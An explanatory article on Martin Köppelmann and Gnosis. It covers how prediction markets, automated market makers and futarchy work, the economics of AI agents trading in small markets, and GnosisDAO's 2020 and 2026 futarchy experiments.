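# Martin Köppelmann on AI agents, prediction markets and AI governance

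## Who Köppelmann is, and how prediction markets and futarchy work

Martin Köppelmann is a software developer and entrepreneur in Berlin who co-founded Gnosis, a company that began in 2015 as a prediction market on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it also runs smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out money by fixed rules. In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay out according to how a future event turns out, so the prices can be read as probabilities. Köppelmann has argued since at least 2016 that these markets can inform collective decisions. He now also argues that AI agents, programs that use an AI model to trade and make payments on their own, can supply the cheap, constant trading the markets have lacked.

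### From the Pirate Party to Gnosis

In 2010 Köppelmann joined Germany's Pirate Party, which practised "liquid democracy". "By default everyone can vote on everything," he recalled in CoinDesk's *Martin Köppelmann Is Fighting to Keep Crypto Tech on Track* (2023), but members could also lend their vote to someone they trusted. When members were deciding whether to support a eurozone bailout for Greece, Köppelmann found he first had to learn how money and central banking work, and that reading led him to Bitcoin.

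Köppelmann and Stefan George, who had both studied IT systems engineering at the Hasso Plattner Institute, started a prediction market for Bitcoin in 2013, called Fairlay. According to CoinDesk, it grew into the largest bitcoin-based prediction market before Köppelmann sold it. In The Defiant's *The Only Thing Where I Probably Agree With Arca is That GNO*, a late 2020 interview, George said that he hadn't even known the term "prediction market" then and had seen only a crude business case, though Köppelmann might have thought otherwise. George also called Fairlay "very centralized" because the company's server ran the market and its wallet held the customers' bitcoin.

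Ethereum offered a way to put the rules and the money into smart contracts instead. The two founders met Joe Lubin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and in 2015 started Gnosis inside his firm ConsenSys. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Prediction Market Project Gnosis Sets ICO Launch Date* (2017) reported that Gnosis had a team of eight as it prepared to leave ConsenSys two years later. In April 2017 Gnosis sold part of the supply of a new token, GNO, in twelve minutes for $12.5 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, which then cost about $50. By late 2020 the rise in ether's price had increased Gnosis's treasury to around $100 million, so the company could continue for years without a product that covered its costs.

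### How a prediction market works

A market on whether a new bridge will open by 1 June has two outcome tokens, which are claims that pay a fixed amount if one named outcome happens and nothing otherwise. The YES token pays $1 if the bridge opens in time, and the NO token pays $1 if it does not. If YES trades at $0.60, a trader who puts the chance at 75% expects to get $0.75 per token, so she buys and pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 50% buys NO at $0.40 instead, which pushes the price of YES down. If the price of YES stays at $0.60, it can serve as the market's estimate of a 60% chance. This estimate is only approximate, because fees, the wait for payment and differences in traders' wealth also affect the price.

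The best-known case for trusting such prices comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whom Nystrom's *Gnosis* (2018) listed among the company's advisers. Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that anyone who spots an error in a market price can make money by trading on it, while people who overrate their own knowledge lose money until they stop trading. He points to racetrack odds that improved on experts' predictions, and to betting markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the official forecasts of printer sales. He grants that the odds on long shots tend to be inaccurate where trading is expensive.

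Anyone can create a pair of tokens, one YES and one NO, by locking $1 in a smart contract, and anyone holding a pair can return it for $1. After the event, the winning token can be redeemed for $1. Polymarket's *How Positions Work* calls these operations split, merge and redeem. Exactly one token in each pair pays out, so the contract always holds enough to settle. Splitting and merging also keep the two prices adding up to about $1. If YES sold for $0.60 and NO for $0.45, traders could split dollars into pairs and sell each pair for $1.05, and they would keep doing so until the total fell back to about $1.

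A buyer in a prediction market still needs a seller. *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets*, by Gnosis, gives the example of Alice, who thinks the chance of rain on Saturday is at least 80%, and Bob, who thinks it is at most 70%. They can bet at 75%, with Alice putting in $7.50 and Bob $2.50. Alice gets the $10 if it rains, and Bob gets it if it doesn't. But they have to find each other and agree on terms, and on an obscure question there may be nobody to take the other side. An automated market maker is a program that takes the other side itself, at a price it always quotes by formula.

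Gnosis offered two designs. One, the constant product market maker, keeps the number of YES tokens it holds times the number of NO tokens constant. If someone funds it with $10, it splits the money into 10 YES and 10 NO tokens, so the product is 100 and the odds are even. Alice then pays $10 for YES tokens. The market maker splits her money too, which gives it 20 of each and a product of 400. To bring the product back to 100, it gives Alice 15 YES tokens, leaving 5 YES and 20 NO. It estimates the chance of YES by dividing its NO tokens by its total tokens, which gives 20/25, or 80%.

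The other design, Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, follows the same steps with a different formula. With $10 of funding, it keeps 2^(−y/10) + 2^(−n/10) equal to 1, where y and n are the numbers of YES and NO tokens in stock. Alice's $10 buys her 15.85 tokens under this rule and moves the estimate to 75%.

One small purchase moved the odds that far because only $10 was available to take the other side of the trade. The money available for this is called a market's liquidity. With $1,000 of funding, the same purchase would have moved the constant product market maker only from 50% to about 50.5%. But whoever provides that money may lose it. If it does rain on Saturday, the program with $10 of funding has 5 winning tokens left, worth $5, and Alice has won the other $5. A poorly funded market therefore offers an expert little to win and lets a careless trader push the price far off,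 but funding it better costs the sponsor more.

Gnosis's most lasting contribution to the field is the Conditional Token Framework, its standard set of smart contracts for outcome tokens. Gnosis's *A short primer on Conditional Tokens* explains the problem it solves with two questions about Tesla: whether Elon Musk would step down as CEO by the end of 2020, and whether the share price would close that year below $300. In earlier systems, a token that paid only if both things happened came in two versions, depending on which question came first. Both versions paid in the same circumstances, but traders could not freely exchange one for the other, which split an already small market. The framework keeps all conditions in a single contract, so either order produces the same token. Polymarket, one of the best-known prediction markets, runs on this framework and backs every pair of YES and NO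 tokens with $1 of locked collateral.

### Conditional markets and futarchy

The framework also lets people trade any asset in a conditional market, where trades count only if a stated condition comes true, such as a proposal passing. Otherwise, the market cancels them. Suppose a trader wants to buy a company's shares only if its chief executive leaves. She splits $100 into 100 "leaves" dollars and 100 "stays" dollars, and spends the "leaves" dollars on shares that exist only if the executive leaves. If the executive stays, those shares become worthless, but her "stays" dollars redeem for $100, so she has lost nothing. She can therefore bid what she thinks the shares would be worth after a departure, regardless of how likely the departure is.

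Futarchy is Hanson's scheme for governing with such markets. People vote on a measure of success, and conditional markets pick the policies that traders expect to raise it. Buterin (2014), in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, takes a national government as the example. Vitalik Buterin is the creator of Ethereum, and his post brought the idea to many of its developers. The procedure runs as follows:

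1. Voters or their representatives choose the measure, here a country's GDP ten years from now.
2. Someone proposes to bail out the banks. Two markets open, one for "pass" and one for "fail", each trading a token that will pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP.
3. Trading runs for two weeks. The "pass" token averages $24.94 and the "fail" token $26.20, so traders expect the bailout to leave GDP $1.26 trillion lower.
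4. The government rejects the bailout and cancels all trades on the "pass" market. Trades on the "fail" market stand, and after ten years each token pays according to the actual GDP.

The comparison uses a time-weighted average price, a price averaged over a period, so that a brief spike does not decide the result.

Buterin's first argument for futarchy is that it gives people a reason to study policies. A single voter has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a US national election, and so has little reason to do the kind of research Köppelmann had faced over Greece. A trader who learns something others don't know can profit from it.

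One serious objection is that a rich group could buy "pass" tokens simply to get its way. Hanson and the economist David Friedman answer that others have an incentive to trade against a distorted price and take the manipulator's money. Buterin notes that this works only if they can bring more money to the market than the manipulator can.

Small effects are also hard to price. In another of Buterin's examples, an analyst expects a company's shares to reach $7.20, give or take $2.50, and thinks the chief executive adds only $0.08 to the price. The market prices the shares at $7.70 if the executive stays and $7.40 if not, a gap of $0.30. To profit from the disagreement, the analyst has to sell the "stays" shares and buy the "leaves" shares. But the executive will very probably stay, in which case the market cancels the "leaves" trades and the analyst is left with a bet against the company as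 a whole. Buterin concluded that futarchy suits large decisions better than fine-grained ones. He still thought it promising for decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which are run by smart contracts and token-holder votes. A DAO can use the price of its own token as the measure, and if it uses the markets only to hand out a limited budget, a bad decision can at worst waste that money.

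Conditional prices can also mislead about causes. A company's shares may be priced low "if the chief executive leaves" because boards tend to dismiss the heads of companies already in trouble, not because the departure would do harm. In *Futarchy Details*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson recommends fixing a clear decision time and letting markets make the decision rather than advise on it. A stricter remedy would count trades only when a lottery had picked the proposal, say one time in a hundred, but he admits that deciding by lottery has a real drawback.

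### Köppelmann's early case, and his verdict in 2023

Futarchy appealed to Köppelmann in 2016 because it weighs opinions by how sure people are. Gnosis had just drafted a proposal to add conditional markets to The DAO, a fund on Ethereum that had raised more than $150 million and let its token holders vote on which projects to finance. Someone sure of being right, he said in CoinDesk's *The Father of Futarchy Has an Idea to Reshape DAO Governance* (2016), "could just use more money and therefore have a higher influence". A virtual reality expert, for instance, could bet heavily on a virtual reality project and leave other questions alone. In liquid democracy, by contrast, every member starts with one vote. But under futarchy, a rich trader who is confident and wrong has the same influence as one who is right. Losses should shrink that trader's influence over time, though this may take a long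 time in an organization that makes only a few large decisions a year.

In April 2016, Köppelmann and his colleague Matt Liston won a $15,000 grant from the Ethereum Foundation for three experiments. Two were to test the danger of manipulation by giving some participants a reason to distort the price. The third would try out Hanson's question of whether to hire a chief executive. Gnosis had hoped The DAO would become a customer, but it never did, because a theft soon crippled it. The theft was among the topics when Köppelmann appeared on the podcast Epicenter, in the episode *Gnosis*.

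He also saw uses for prediction markets in ordinary companies. Shortly before the 2017 token sale, he told IBTimes UK in *Ethereum-based Gnosis chooses Dutch auction-style ICO* that auction houses sometimes guarantee a seller a minimum price. A house that guarantees $15 million for a painting and sells it for $12 million loses $3 million, so a market forecast of the price would be useful. IQ.wiki's *Martin Köppelmann* paraphrases an interview with Mike Parker in which he argued more broadly that markets that forecast the effects of a possible decision could help established organizations gather knowledge from outsiders, provided that their leaders learned to value collective intelligence. When the company launched GnosisDAO, the organization in which GNO holders vote on its funds and projects, he called such a market "basically the most direct way to ask 'the market' for feedback", according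 to CoinDesk's *New GnosisDao Bets on 'Futarchy,' a Prediction-Market Governance Model* (2020).

"The prediction stuff never became successful," Köppelmann told CoinDesk in December 2023, "but the infrastructure stuff eventually became successful." The successes included Safe, a wallet that requires several keys to release funds, and the exchange CoW Swap. Both grew out of Gnosis's earlier work. Gnosis first built a shared wallet for its own token sale, according to George, and started working on exchange design by studying how people might trade prediction-market tokens.

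The verdict fits Gnosis's own markets better than its code. Polymarket had adopted the Conditional Token Framework, so the token mechanics were probably not at fault. CoinDesk printed no explanation from Köppelmann, but Buterin had listed a plausible one among the objections to futarchy in 2014. Traders in a prediction market can win only what other traders lose, and trading takes time and effort, so most people sensibly stay away. With few people trading, an expert cannot earn enough to pay for research, and the price then contains little useful information. Hanson's answer is to subsidize the markets, with a budget of roughly a third of the value that proposals add. But for a question that matters only to one small organization, the subsidy may be too small to compensate anyone for the time the research takes. Gnosis has acknowledged that prediction markets have only a fraction of the liquidity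 of decentralized exchanges. After 2023, it was still unclear who would trade on thousands of minor questions, and at what cost.

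## Why he thinks AI agents can make small prediction markets work, and what the evidence shows

Köppelmann thinks AI agents could do the trading in small prediction markets. He was a guest on Sina Habibian's podcast *Into the Bytecode* in March 2024. According to the chapter list, the episode spends ten minutes on "agents and prediction markets as interconnected concepts" and then covers "why now for prediction markets". The show notes link to Prediction Prophet, an agent that Polywrap built with Gnosis and Autonolas, the AI agent project now called Olas. The chapter list doesn't include his reasoning, so the detailed argument here comes from Gnosis's publications and from Buterin, who made a similar case at the time.

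In a forum post called *Gnosis and Autonolas*, Gnosis explained why it had backed Autonolas early. It argued that agents can already collect information online and that prediction markets can measure how good that information is. An organization could therefore "hire" agents without choosing among them. It would open a market on its question and put in some money, and any agent that improved the price could expect to earn part of that money. The post uses "we" throughout, so it gives the company's view and not necessarily Köppelmann's own.

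Gnosis also set up a team, Gnosis AI, to build such traders. In the team's launch post, Gnosis called "rational market participants" the crucial missing ingredient. The markets already offered agents a task, answering the question, and a reward, the liquidity behind it. The team hoped that accurate prices would then attract people, whose money would attract more agents.

### What a $10 market pays

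The logarithmic market scoring rule shows how little a small market offers its traders. Its one parameter, b, sets how much money it takes to move the price. On a yes/no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, so a $10 subsidy gives b = 10/ln 2, or about 14.43.

Suppose a trader rightly believes that the chance is 70%. She pays $7.37 for 12.22 YES tokens, which raises the price to 70%. She stops there because any further token would cost more than the $0.70 she expects it to pay. If the answer is yes she makes $4.85, and if it is no she loses her $7.37. Her expected gain is

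14.43 × [0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5)] ≈ $1.19.

A person who makes $1.19 from half an hour of research earns about $2.40 an hour and has to risk $7.37. An agent that spends five cents on the same research keeps $1.14. Under the constant product formula, the same belief would be worth $0.83 instead of $1.19.

Blockchain fees also have to be very low. Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025) puts the fee on Gnosis Chain, the company's own blockchain, at $0.0001 per 100,000 units of computation, so a trade costs a fraction of a cent. Fees on Ethereum have at times reached $80.

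But the expected gain depends heavily on how wrong the starting price is. A trader who puts the probability at 55% instead of 70% can expect to gain only 7 cents. The order of trading also matters, because once one agent has moved the price to 70%, a second agent with the same belief has nothing to gain. A thousand agents that consult the same AI model would therefore be competing for a single $1.19, and would add little information beyond the first agent's.

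Good research may also cost more than a few cents. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blog's author asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and answered 7%, for $8 in credits. To earn back $8, an agent would need a market with a subsidy of about $67 if it corrected the price from 50% to 70%, or about $1,100 if it corrected the price from 50% to 55%. An agent's owner may pay less than the retail price, and cheaper models may be good enough for easy questions. Still, the $10 market works only when the research is very cheap or the starting price is far off.

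### Buterin's two essays

Buterin explained the economics in January 2024, in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024). He wrote that people would ignore a market with a $50 subsidy, but that thousands of AIs would "easily swarm all over the question", since they work for less than $1 an hour. The trader in the example above would have $0.69 left after half an hour of research at $1 an hour.

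He argues that the incentive to answer a single question may be tiny, but an AI that predicts well in general could be worth millions to its owner, who can use it on every market. The owner can spread the cost of building it over a very large number of small rewards. A person can also apply their skill to many questions, but each new question takes more of their time.

Thousands of small markets also need someone to decide who won. Buterin proposed that AIs handle the early rounds of any dispute, with people stepping in only when both sides have staked large sums. He thought this could allow markets on whether a social media post breaks the rules or whether a website is a scam. *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Synergies Between AI and Blockchains*, Fernau's summary of the essay, reported that Buterin considered AIs as players in such human-made games the most viable short-term combination of AI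 and blockchains, and AIs as judges the riskiest.

He returned to the subject in November 2024, when he gave the name "info finance" to designing a market around a fact one wants to know. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, he expected the most interesting uses to be "millions of mini-markets" on decisions that each matter little. The obstacle was still the one he had listed in 2014, that an expert cannot earn enough in a thin market to pay for research. He thought that with AI traders, a market with only $10 of volume could produce reasonably good information, and that any subsidy it needed would be small.

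The essays resemble Gnosis's work, but the order of events does not show who got the idea from whom. Köppelmann and Buterin had both spoken on the panel *Prediction Markets* at Devcon 1, an Ethereum conference, in 2015. Olas's trading agent has run since 2023, according to Olas's *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026), and Gnosis Pay's *GnosisVC* dates Gnosis's investment in the project to the same year. Buterin's first essay followed in January 2024. A month later he told Habibian, in *Vitalik Buterin on making sense in a changing world* (2024), that Köppelmann had "been doing a lot of stuff around AI participating in Omen", Gnosis's prediction market, and that his own latest post linked to this experiment, called AIOmen.

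Buterin knew of Köppelmann's work early on, and Gnosis AI cited Buterin's January essay in its launch post. David Minarsch, a co-founder of Olas, gave a five-minute talk at Devcon called "AI Agents x Prediction Markets" on 14 November 2024, after the info finance essay appeared. The Devcon programme lists the talk under a day devoted to d/acc, Buterin's call to speed up defensive technologies.

### One market, from question to payout

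Gnosis built Omen on its Conditional Token Framework, and another organization, DXdao, later managed it. Olas Predict is the group of agents that Olas and Gnosis set to work there. A typical market goes through four steps:

1. A creator agent writes a question and opens a market on it. Olas' *Coding Clairvoyance*, a page for a programming contest, gives the funding as 10 xDAI, Gnosis Chain's dollar-pegged currency, with ten markets closing each day.
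2. A trader agent finds the market and pays a mech, an AI service for other agents, to estimate the probability. Olas' *Omenstrat* describes mechs as using AI tools to analyse news and data.
3. The trader compares the estimate with the price and buys YES or NO tokens.
4. After the event, a closer agent finalizes the market, and the trader collects any winnings.

The funding matches the $10 example almost exactly, so Olas Predict is a direct trial of the idea. It shows that agents can run the whole process. But since a program also chooses the questions, a market can open, trade and close even if nobody wanted to know the answer.

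Both companies have published figures on the trial. In November 2024, Olas (2024) reported more than 300 active agents a day, over 340,000 transactions a month and 79% prediction accuracy. By July 2025, Gnosis counted 361 daily agents and 8.2 million transactions. In January 2026, Olas put total transactions at over 13 million, 10 million of them between agents.

Köppelmann endorsed the results in the 2024 case study, saying the agents had achieved "unprecedented accuracy and engagement levels". He also credited them with most Safe wallet transactions on Gnosis Chain, while the case study's figure was "35%+".

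Gnosis and Olas both had a commercial interest in these numbers. Olas promotes its agents to the public, and the agents bring activity to Gnosis's blockchain. GnosisDAO also owned Olas's token, OLAS. In *Gnosis Factor Disbursements*, GnosisDAO's treasury managers reported that they had received 8.5 million OLAS from the DAO's investment and planned to lock up 6 million for six months as a sign of commitment.

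The transaction counts show that the agents are active and that the blockchain can handle their transactions cheaply, but not whether the prices were accurate. About three quarters of the 13 million transactions were between agents, and a trader that requests an estimate from a mech adds to the count even if the estimate is useless. The counts also don't show how many people looked at a price or acted differently because of it.

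Accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Gnosis AI reported about 65% for its best agents, against Olas's 79%. An agent can be right 79% of the time by backing obvious favourites, but if it pays an average of $0.82 per token, it loses an average of three cents on each one. A better test would check, over many questions, whether the market's price was closer to the outcome just before the agents traded or afterwards.

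### How good AI forecasters have become

Contests between AI models and human forecasters provide better evidence. The forecasting website Metaculus scores both on a common scale. Astral Codex Ten used its data to estimate that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026, against 36 for top professionals, and would match them in about six months. These systems add research tools and a step-by-step procedure to a general model. Metaculus found that these additions improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

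In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer tournament, Preseen's entry ranked 40th, though two other AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten judged the best people and the best AIs too close to rank. In Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest on finance, Preseen's AI beat every human entrant.

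Trading profits are a direct test of the AIs against market prices. Preseen's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large US prediction market. Part of its advantage was that an AI can go through hundreds of markets a week. A skilled person may need hours to find one mispriced market and work out a probability, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. This supports Köppelmann's case because AI traders will pursue gains too small for most people to bother with.

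When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether the AI could repeat this result, he said no, because it had already taken the easy money and similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest. Correcting the pricing mistakes helps people who read the prices, but traders earn less as prices improve, so someone has to keep adding money if the agents are to keep working.

Olas's own agents have had less success. In February 2026 the company launched Polystrat, an agent that trades on Polymarket for its owner, according to an interview with Minarsch that the crypto exchange MEXC reposted. Minarsch put the agents' accuracy at 56% to 69% in crypto.news' *Pearl prediction markets and the long tail of AI liquidity*, which is based on a conversation on 31 March 2026. He said they had done two to three times as well as human traders, and that some had doubled their owners' money. But the agents as a group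 were "not yet at a fleet-wide break even", though they could still be doing better than human traders if those traders lose even more.

Minarsch thinks that AI agents may already make up more than half of the traders in prediction markets, though he stresses that nobody knows exactly. He expects them to take over the "long tail", the many small markets that people have no time for. Polystrat doesn't yet trade much like that. It selects markets by their liquidity and time to close, and concentrates on political news that will be settled within four or five days. These rules are sensible for an agent that trades with its owner's savings, but they suggest that the low cost of agents' work won't be enough to bring them to a market with little money in it, or to one that ties up their funds for a year.

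### Who asks the questions, and who pays

Prediction markets have grown since 2024, but mostly not the kinds Köppelmann and Buterin hoped for. Kalshi and Polymarket handled over $44 billion of trading in 2025. According to Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, sports made up roughly 65% of the volume on both platforms, and science and technology a little over 1%. Sports fans bet for fun and are willing to lose, which gives skilled traders a reason to take part, but few people bet for fun on questions like whether a software team will meet its deadline.

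By February 2026 Buterin had begun to worry that prediction markets were turning to sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets, which he said had "dopamine value" but gave society little information (The Block, *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*, 2026). He wrote that a platform that relies on gamblers to supply skilled traders' profits has a reason to encourage bad bets. Buterin was himself an investor in Polymarket, having taken part in a $45 million funding round.

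Buterin proposed replacing the gamblers with people who want protection against rising costs. An AI model on a person's own computer would analyze her spending and buy a basket of claims that pay out if, say, food or housing in her region becomes more expensive. She would accept a small expected loss, as she does with insurance, and that loss would pay the skilled traders. This could support markets on rents and food prices, but it wouldn't help with questions that affect nobody's cost of living, such as which of two small projects an organization should fund.

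A sponsor has to fund the markets for those questions. A million markets with $10 each would tie up $10 million, although the sponsor would lose only part of it. In the earlier example, the trader's expected gain of $1.19 is also the sponsor's expected loss, which is a small amount to pay for moving an estimate from 50% to 70%. But anyone can read a public market's price for free. Buterin describes the predictions as a public good, and people tend to pay too little for public goods because they can wait for someone else to pay.

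A sponsor can also skip the market and ask an AI forecaster directly. FutureSearch charged $8 for a probability with reasons and sources, whereas a $10 market gives only a price. Astral Codex Ten predicts that people will ask AIs directly for ordinary questions. It argues that markets will still be useful when AIs disagree or people suspect one of bias, because a market shows which AI wins money from the others and gives everyone the same number to refer to. This is a good reason for markets on contested public questions. A small organization with a routine question could instead ask three AIs and take the middle answer.

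Asking an AI directly can't capture knowledge that nobody has written down. An employee who already knows that a project will be late needs no research and could make up to $10 in the example market for a few minutes' work. Agents would help by keeping the price reasonable until such an employee traded. But this depends on human traders, whom the small markets failed to attract in the first place, so the organization would have to make trading very easy for them.

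The difficulty of finding paying customers also came up inside GnosisDAO. In September 2024, Venky, Leonardo and Diogo asked the DAO in *GIP-113* for about $400,000 and 600 GNO to develop Presagio, a new website for Omen that would show the AI agents' predictions and the research behind them. They wanted to increase transactions by at least 500%. One member replied that this isn't hard "if you have 10 daily transactions", and asked who would use the site, given that Polymarket already dominated the market. The team answered that it had no revenue, charged no fees and wanted to attract users first. Gnosis later described Presagio as backed by the proposal.

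The team had also learned from the first version of Omen that liquidity providers need large trading volumes to profit. In a $10 market they should expect to lose money, so funding one makes sense only as a payment for information. Gnosis's forum post named DAOs as likely customers, and GnosisDAO had a large treasury and regularly decided how to spend it.

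## Futarchy at GnosisDAO, from the 2020 launch to the 2026 pilot

Gnosis intended GnosisDAO to be such a customer from its launch in November 2020. It set aside 1,000 ether and 20,000 GNO for markets on the DAO's own proposals. GNO holders would still decide by voting and could ignore the markets. "We are not going all in on futarchy on day 1," Köppelmann told CoinDesk. A Gnosis press release carried by Coinspeaker called the arrangement "minimum viable futarchy". In CryptoPotato's *Gnosis Launches World's First Prediction Market for Decentralized Governance*, Köppelmann said it could set a pattern for "organizational and corporate governance for the decades to come".

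### Gnosis Impact

According to GnosisDAO's *README*, a guide to its procedure, a proposal in its final stage needed two markets on Omen and a vote on Snapshot, a voting website for DAO members. In both markets, traders bet on whether the proposal would pass, using GNO in one and a stablecoin, a token meant to stay at one dollar, in the other. An app called Gnosis Impact compared the two markets and displayed the proposal's expected effect on the price of GNO.

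Suppose GNO trades at $100 and the proposal has a 1% chance of failing. In the stablecoin market, a claim that pays $1 if the proposal fails costs $0.01. In the GNO market, a claim that pays one GNO if it fails should cost 0.01 GNO, or $1. One GNO claim is then worth 100 dollar claims, so the app shows a GNO price of $100 if the proposal fails. But if the GNO claim rises to 0.015 GNO, or $1.50, it is worth 150 dollar claims, and the app shows $150. A gap of half a percentage point between the probabilities implied by the two markets then looks like a 50% gain from rejecting the proposal.

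Something like this happened with the DAO's first proposal, GIP-1. The forum post *Weaknesses of "Gnosis Impact"* explained that the markets implied a price of $154 if GIP-1 failed, which made rejection look very attractive. Yet 99.9% of the roughly 40,000 GNO voted by then was in favour. Traders didn't correct the error because doing so would earn them money only if GIP-1 failed, and they had to pay transaction fees either way.

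The markets also used up the DAO's money. According to another post, *Change the funding structure of Gnosis Impact markets*, once the result of a vote became clear, traders bought all the winning tokens and left the liquidity provider with worthless ones. GIP-5, a proposal to GnosisDAO, cited "known flaws" and proposed making the markets optional until the flaws were fixed, but it failed. In 2021 GNO holders approved jrag.eth's *GIP-9*, which offered 120,000 GNO over a year to people who provided liquidity to prediction markets.

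### The 2026 pilot

On 31 January 2026, Kelvin Santos, writing as kas.eth, asked the DAO to try again in *GIP-145*. Santos is chief executive of Futarchy Labs, where Robin Hanson is chief scientist. The company asked to use $100,000 in GNO and ether, which it would return within nine months, and requested no fee. Two of three keyholders would have to approve any movement of the money.

The new markets price GNO directly. The Conditional Token Framework splits each GNO into a YES token, which turns back into GNO if the proposal passes, and a NO token, which turns back into GNO if the proposal fails. It splits dollars the same way. Traders exchange YES GNO for YES dollars in one pool and NO GNO for NO dollars in another. After the vote, the winning pool holds ordinary GNO and dollars. This removes the flaw that had drained the 2020 markets, because the DAO takes no more risk than it would in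 any GNO exchange pool.

Suppose YES GNO trades at $103 and NO GNO at $100. The estimated impact is 103/100 − 1, or 3%. If the five-day time-weighted average prices have the same gap, the pilot recommends voting for the proposal, because the impact exceeds 1%. A gap of 1% or less produces no recommendation. Snapshot displays the current prices next to the ballot, and voters can vote however they like.

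A holder who expects GNO to be worth only $99 if the proposal passes can split one GNO into a YES token and a NO token, then sell the YES token for 103 YES dollars. If the proposal passes, she has $103, buys back a GNO at $99 and keeps $4. If it fails, her YES dollars are worthless, but her NO token turns back into the GNO she started with.

Köppelmann built an alternative trading interface for these markets with the exchange CoW Swap. GIP-145 links to it and invites others to build their own, since Futarchy Labs' interface still had bugs. CoW Swap lets a trader set the worst price she will accept, or spread a large order over time, which is useful in a small pool. The proposal mentions no other contribution by Köppelmann and doesn't quote him on what he expected from the pilot.

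GNO holders approved the pilot on 14 February, with about 117,290 GNO in favour and 6 against. Kas.eth had proposed three measures of success:

- The markets should give sensible signals. Futarchy Labs would compare the five-day averages with GNO's average price in the 24 hours after the decision.
- Members should find the signals helpful or thought-provoking, and want to continue.
- Each market should attract more than 10 users and $20,000 of trading.

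The first measure is weak. If the market's estimate is a 3% gain and all cryptocurrencies fall by 5% that day, GNO will probably drop even if the estimate was right. The comparison also can't check the price for the outcome that didn't happen. Santos raised the first problem in 2025, when Velora, a cryptocurrency trading protocol, was considering a similar pilot. He pointed out that the token of another project, MakerDAO, had lost about 20% within ten days of a rebranding, and that nobody could tell whether the rebranding was the reason.

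### No published results, and a vote that would have tested the markets

Futarchy Labs promised a comprehensive report near the end of the pilot. By mid-November 2026, nine months had passed since the vote, but as of early December neither the company nor the DAO appeared to have published one. They also seem to have released no totals for traders or volume, no review of the signals and no account of AI agents taking part. The trades are on a public blockchain, so someone could still compile many of these figures.

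Most of the DAO's votes were too one-sided for the markets to add much. In DefiLlama's list of votes up to late August, every numbered proposal put to a vote after the pilot's approval, except GIP-150, had at least 96% support. As with GIP-1, traders had little to gain from working out what GNO would be worth if one of these proposals failed.

GIP-150, in May, would have let holders exchange GNO for a share of the DAO's treasury. That share was worth roughly $170 per token while GNO traded near $132, according to yyctrader's *Gnosis Treasury Redemption Vote Swings as Whale Counters Cofounder*. Co-founder Stefan George voted against the proposal, and then a single wallet with 67,000 GNO voted for it and put it back in the lead. In the end, 72% of the votes were against, and turnout was five times that of GIP-145.

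A conditional market would probably have favoured GIP-150, since the exchange offered more than the token's price. But one opponent, the analyst Ignas, argued that the proposal would cut off funding for Gnosis Pay, Circles and Gnosis Chain, which people use. A holder who cares about those projects can reasonably vote against a proposal that would raise the GNO price. The DAO must therefore agree that it wants to raise the price before it uses a market's estimate of the price effect to decide.

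The NO price would also have been hard to interpret. In June, GnosisDAO approved *GIP-151*, a narrower redemption that the founding team had helped design. Traders who were already expecting such a compromise in May would have paid more for GNO conditional on GIP-150 failing, which would have narrowed the gap between the two prices. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that an organization first consider committing not to adopt the proposal for a long time if it fails now. That would make the comparison clearer, but it might also have ruled out the compromise.

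One alternative to the token price is a measure closer to the proposal's purpose. *Conditional Markets for GIP Proposals*, an early forum post, suggested forecasting results such as the number of voters in the month after a proposal passed. Santos defends the token price, arguing that people can manipulate narrower measures. In the discussion of Velora's *PIP-72*, he cited an experiment by Uniswap Labs and the company Butter that measured deposits over one month. The winning project, Morpho, offered depositors incentives during that month, and its deposits fell from $141.7 million to $80.5 million soon afterwards.

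### Few traders and small rewards

Even with the whole $100,000 in one proposal's pools, the reward for correcting a price is small. At a GNO price of $100, each pool would hold 500 GNO and $50,000, since the same money funds both the YES and the NO pool. If the pools use the constant product formula, someone can push the YES price from $100 to $103 with about $744. A trader who knows the right price is $100 can push it back and earn about $11, but only if the proposal passes. GIP-145 allowed Futarchy Labs to concentrate the liquidity up to fivefold around the current price, which would raise the reward to about $55.

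An AI agent could profit from these amounts if its research cost little enough. A FutureSearch forecast costs $8, which would leave $3 of the $11. The agent would also have to estimate a proposal's effect on GNO's price to within a percent or two. AI forecasters have good records on elections and economic data, but that doesn't show they can make this kind of estimate.

AI agents would handle the repetitive steps of trading better than people do. A participant in a futarchy trial at Optimism, another Ethereum-based network, complained in *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions* of having to sign six transactions for each project. A team at ETHGlobal's Open Agents hackathon built a prototype in which AI traders forecast the "pass" and "fail" outcomes separately and trade on them.

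Velora's pilot had even less money than GnosisDAO's. Velora's members approved $50,000 for six months, with targets of 10 to 40 traders and $5,000 to $25,000 of trading per market. One delegate thought 20 to 40 traders were too few to inform governance, and another asked how Futarchy Labs would know that the traders were different people. AI agents make this harder to know, because one owner can meet GnosisDAO's target of more than 10 users by running 11 agents with the same model.

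The results from other DAOs are mixed. A delegate who followed Optimism's trial told Velora that it had over 400 forecasters left after the organizers removed thousands of fake accounts. The forecasters found some strong projects that the grants council had missed, but they also chose one of the worst and consistently overestimated the effects. They used play money, so real stakes might produce better forecasts. At Kleros, an online arbitration service, some voters cited a negative market forecast as a reason for rejecting a proposal. That shows an advisory price can influence a vote, but not that the voters were right, and the report comes from someone who works with Kleros and helped write Velora's proposal.

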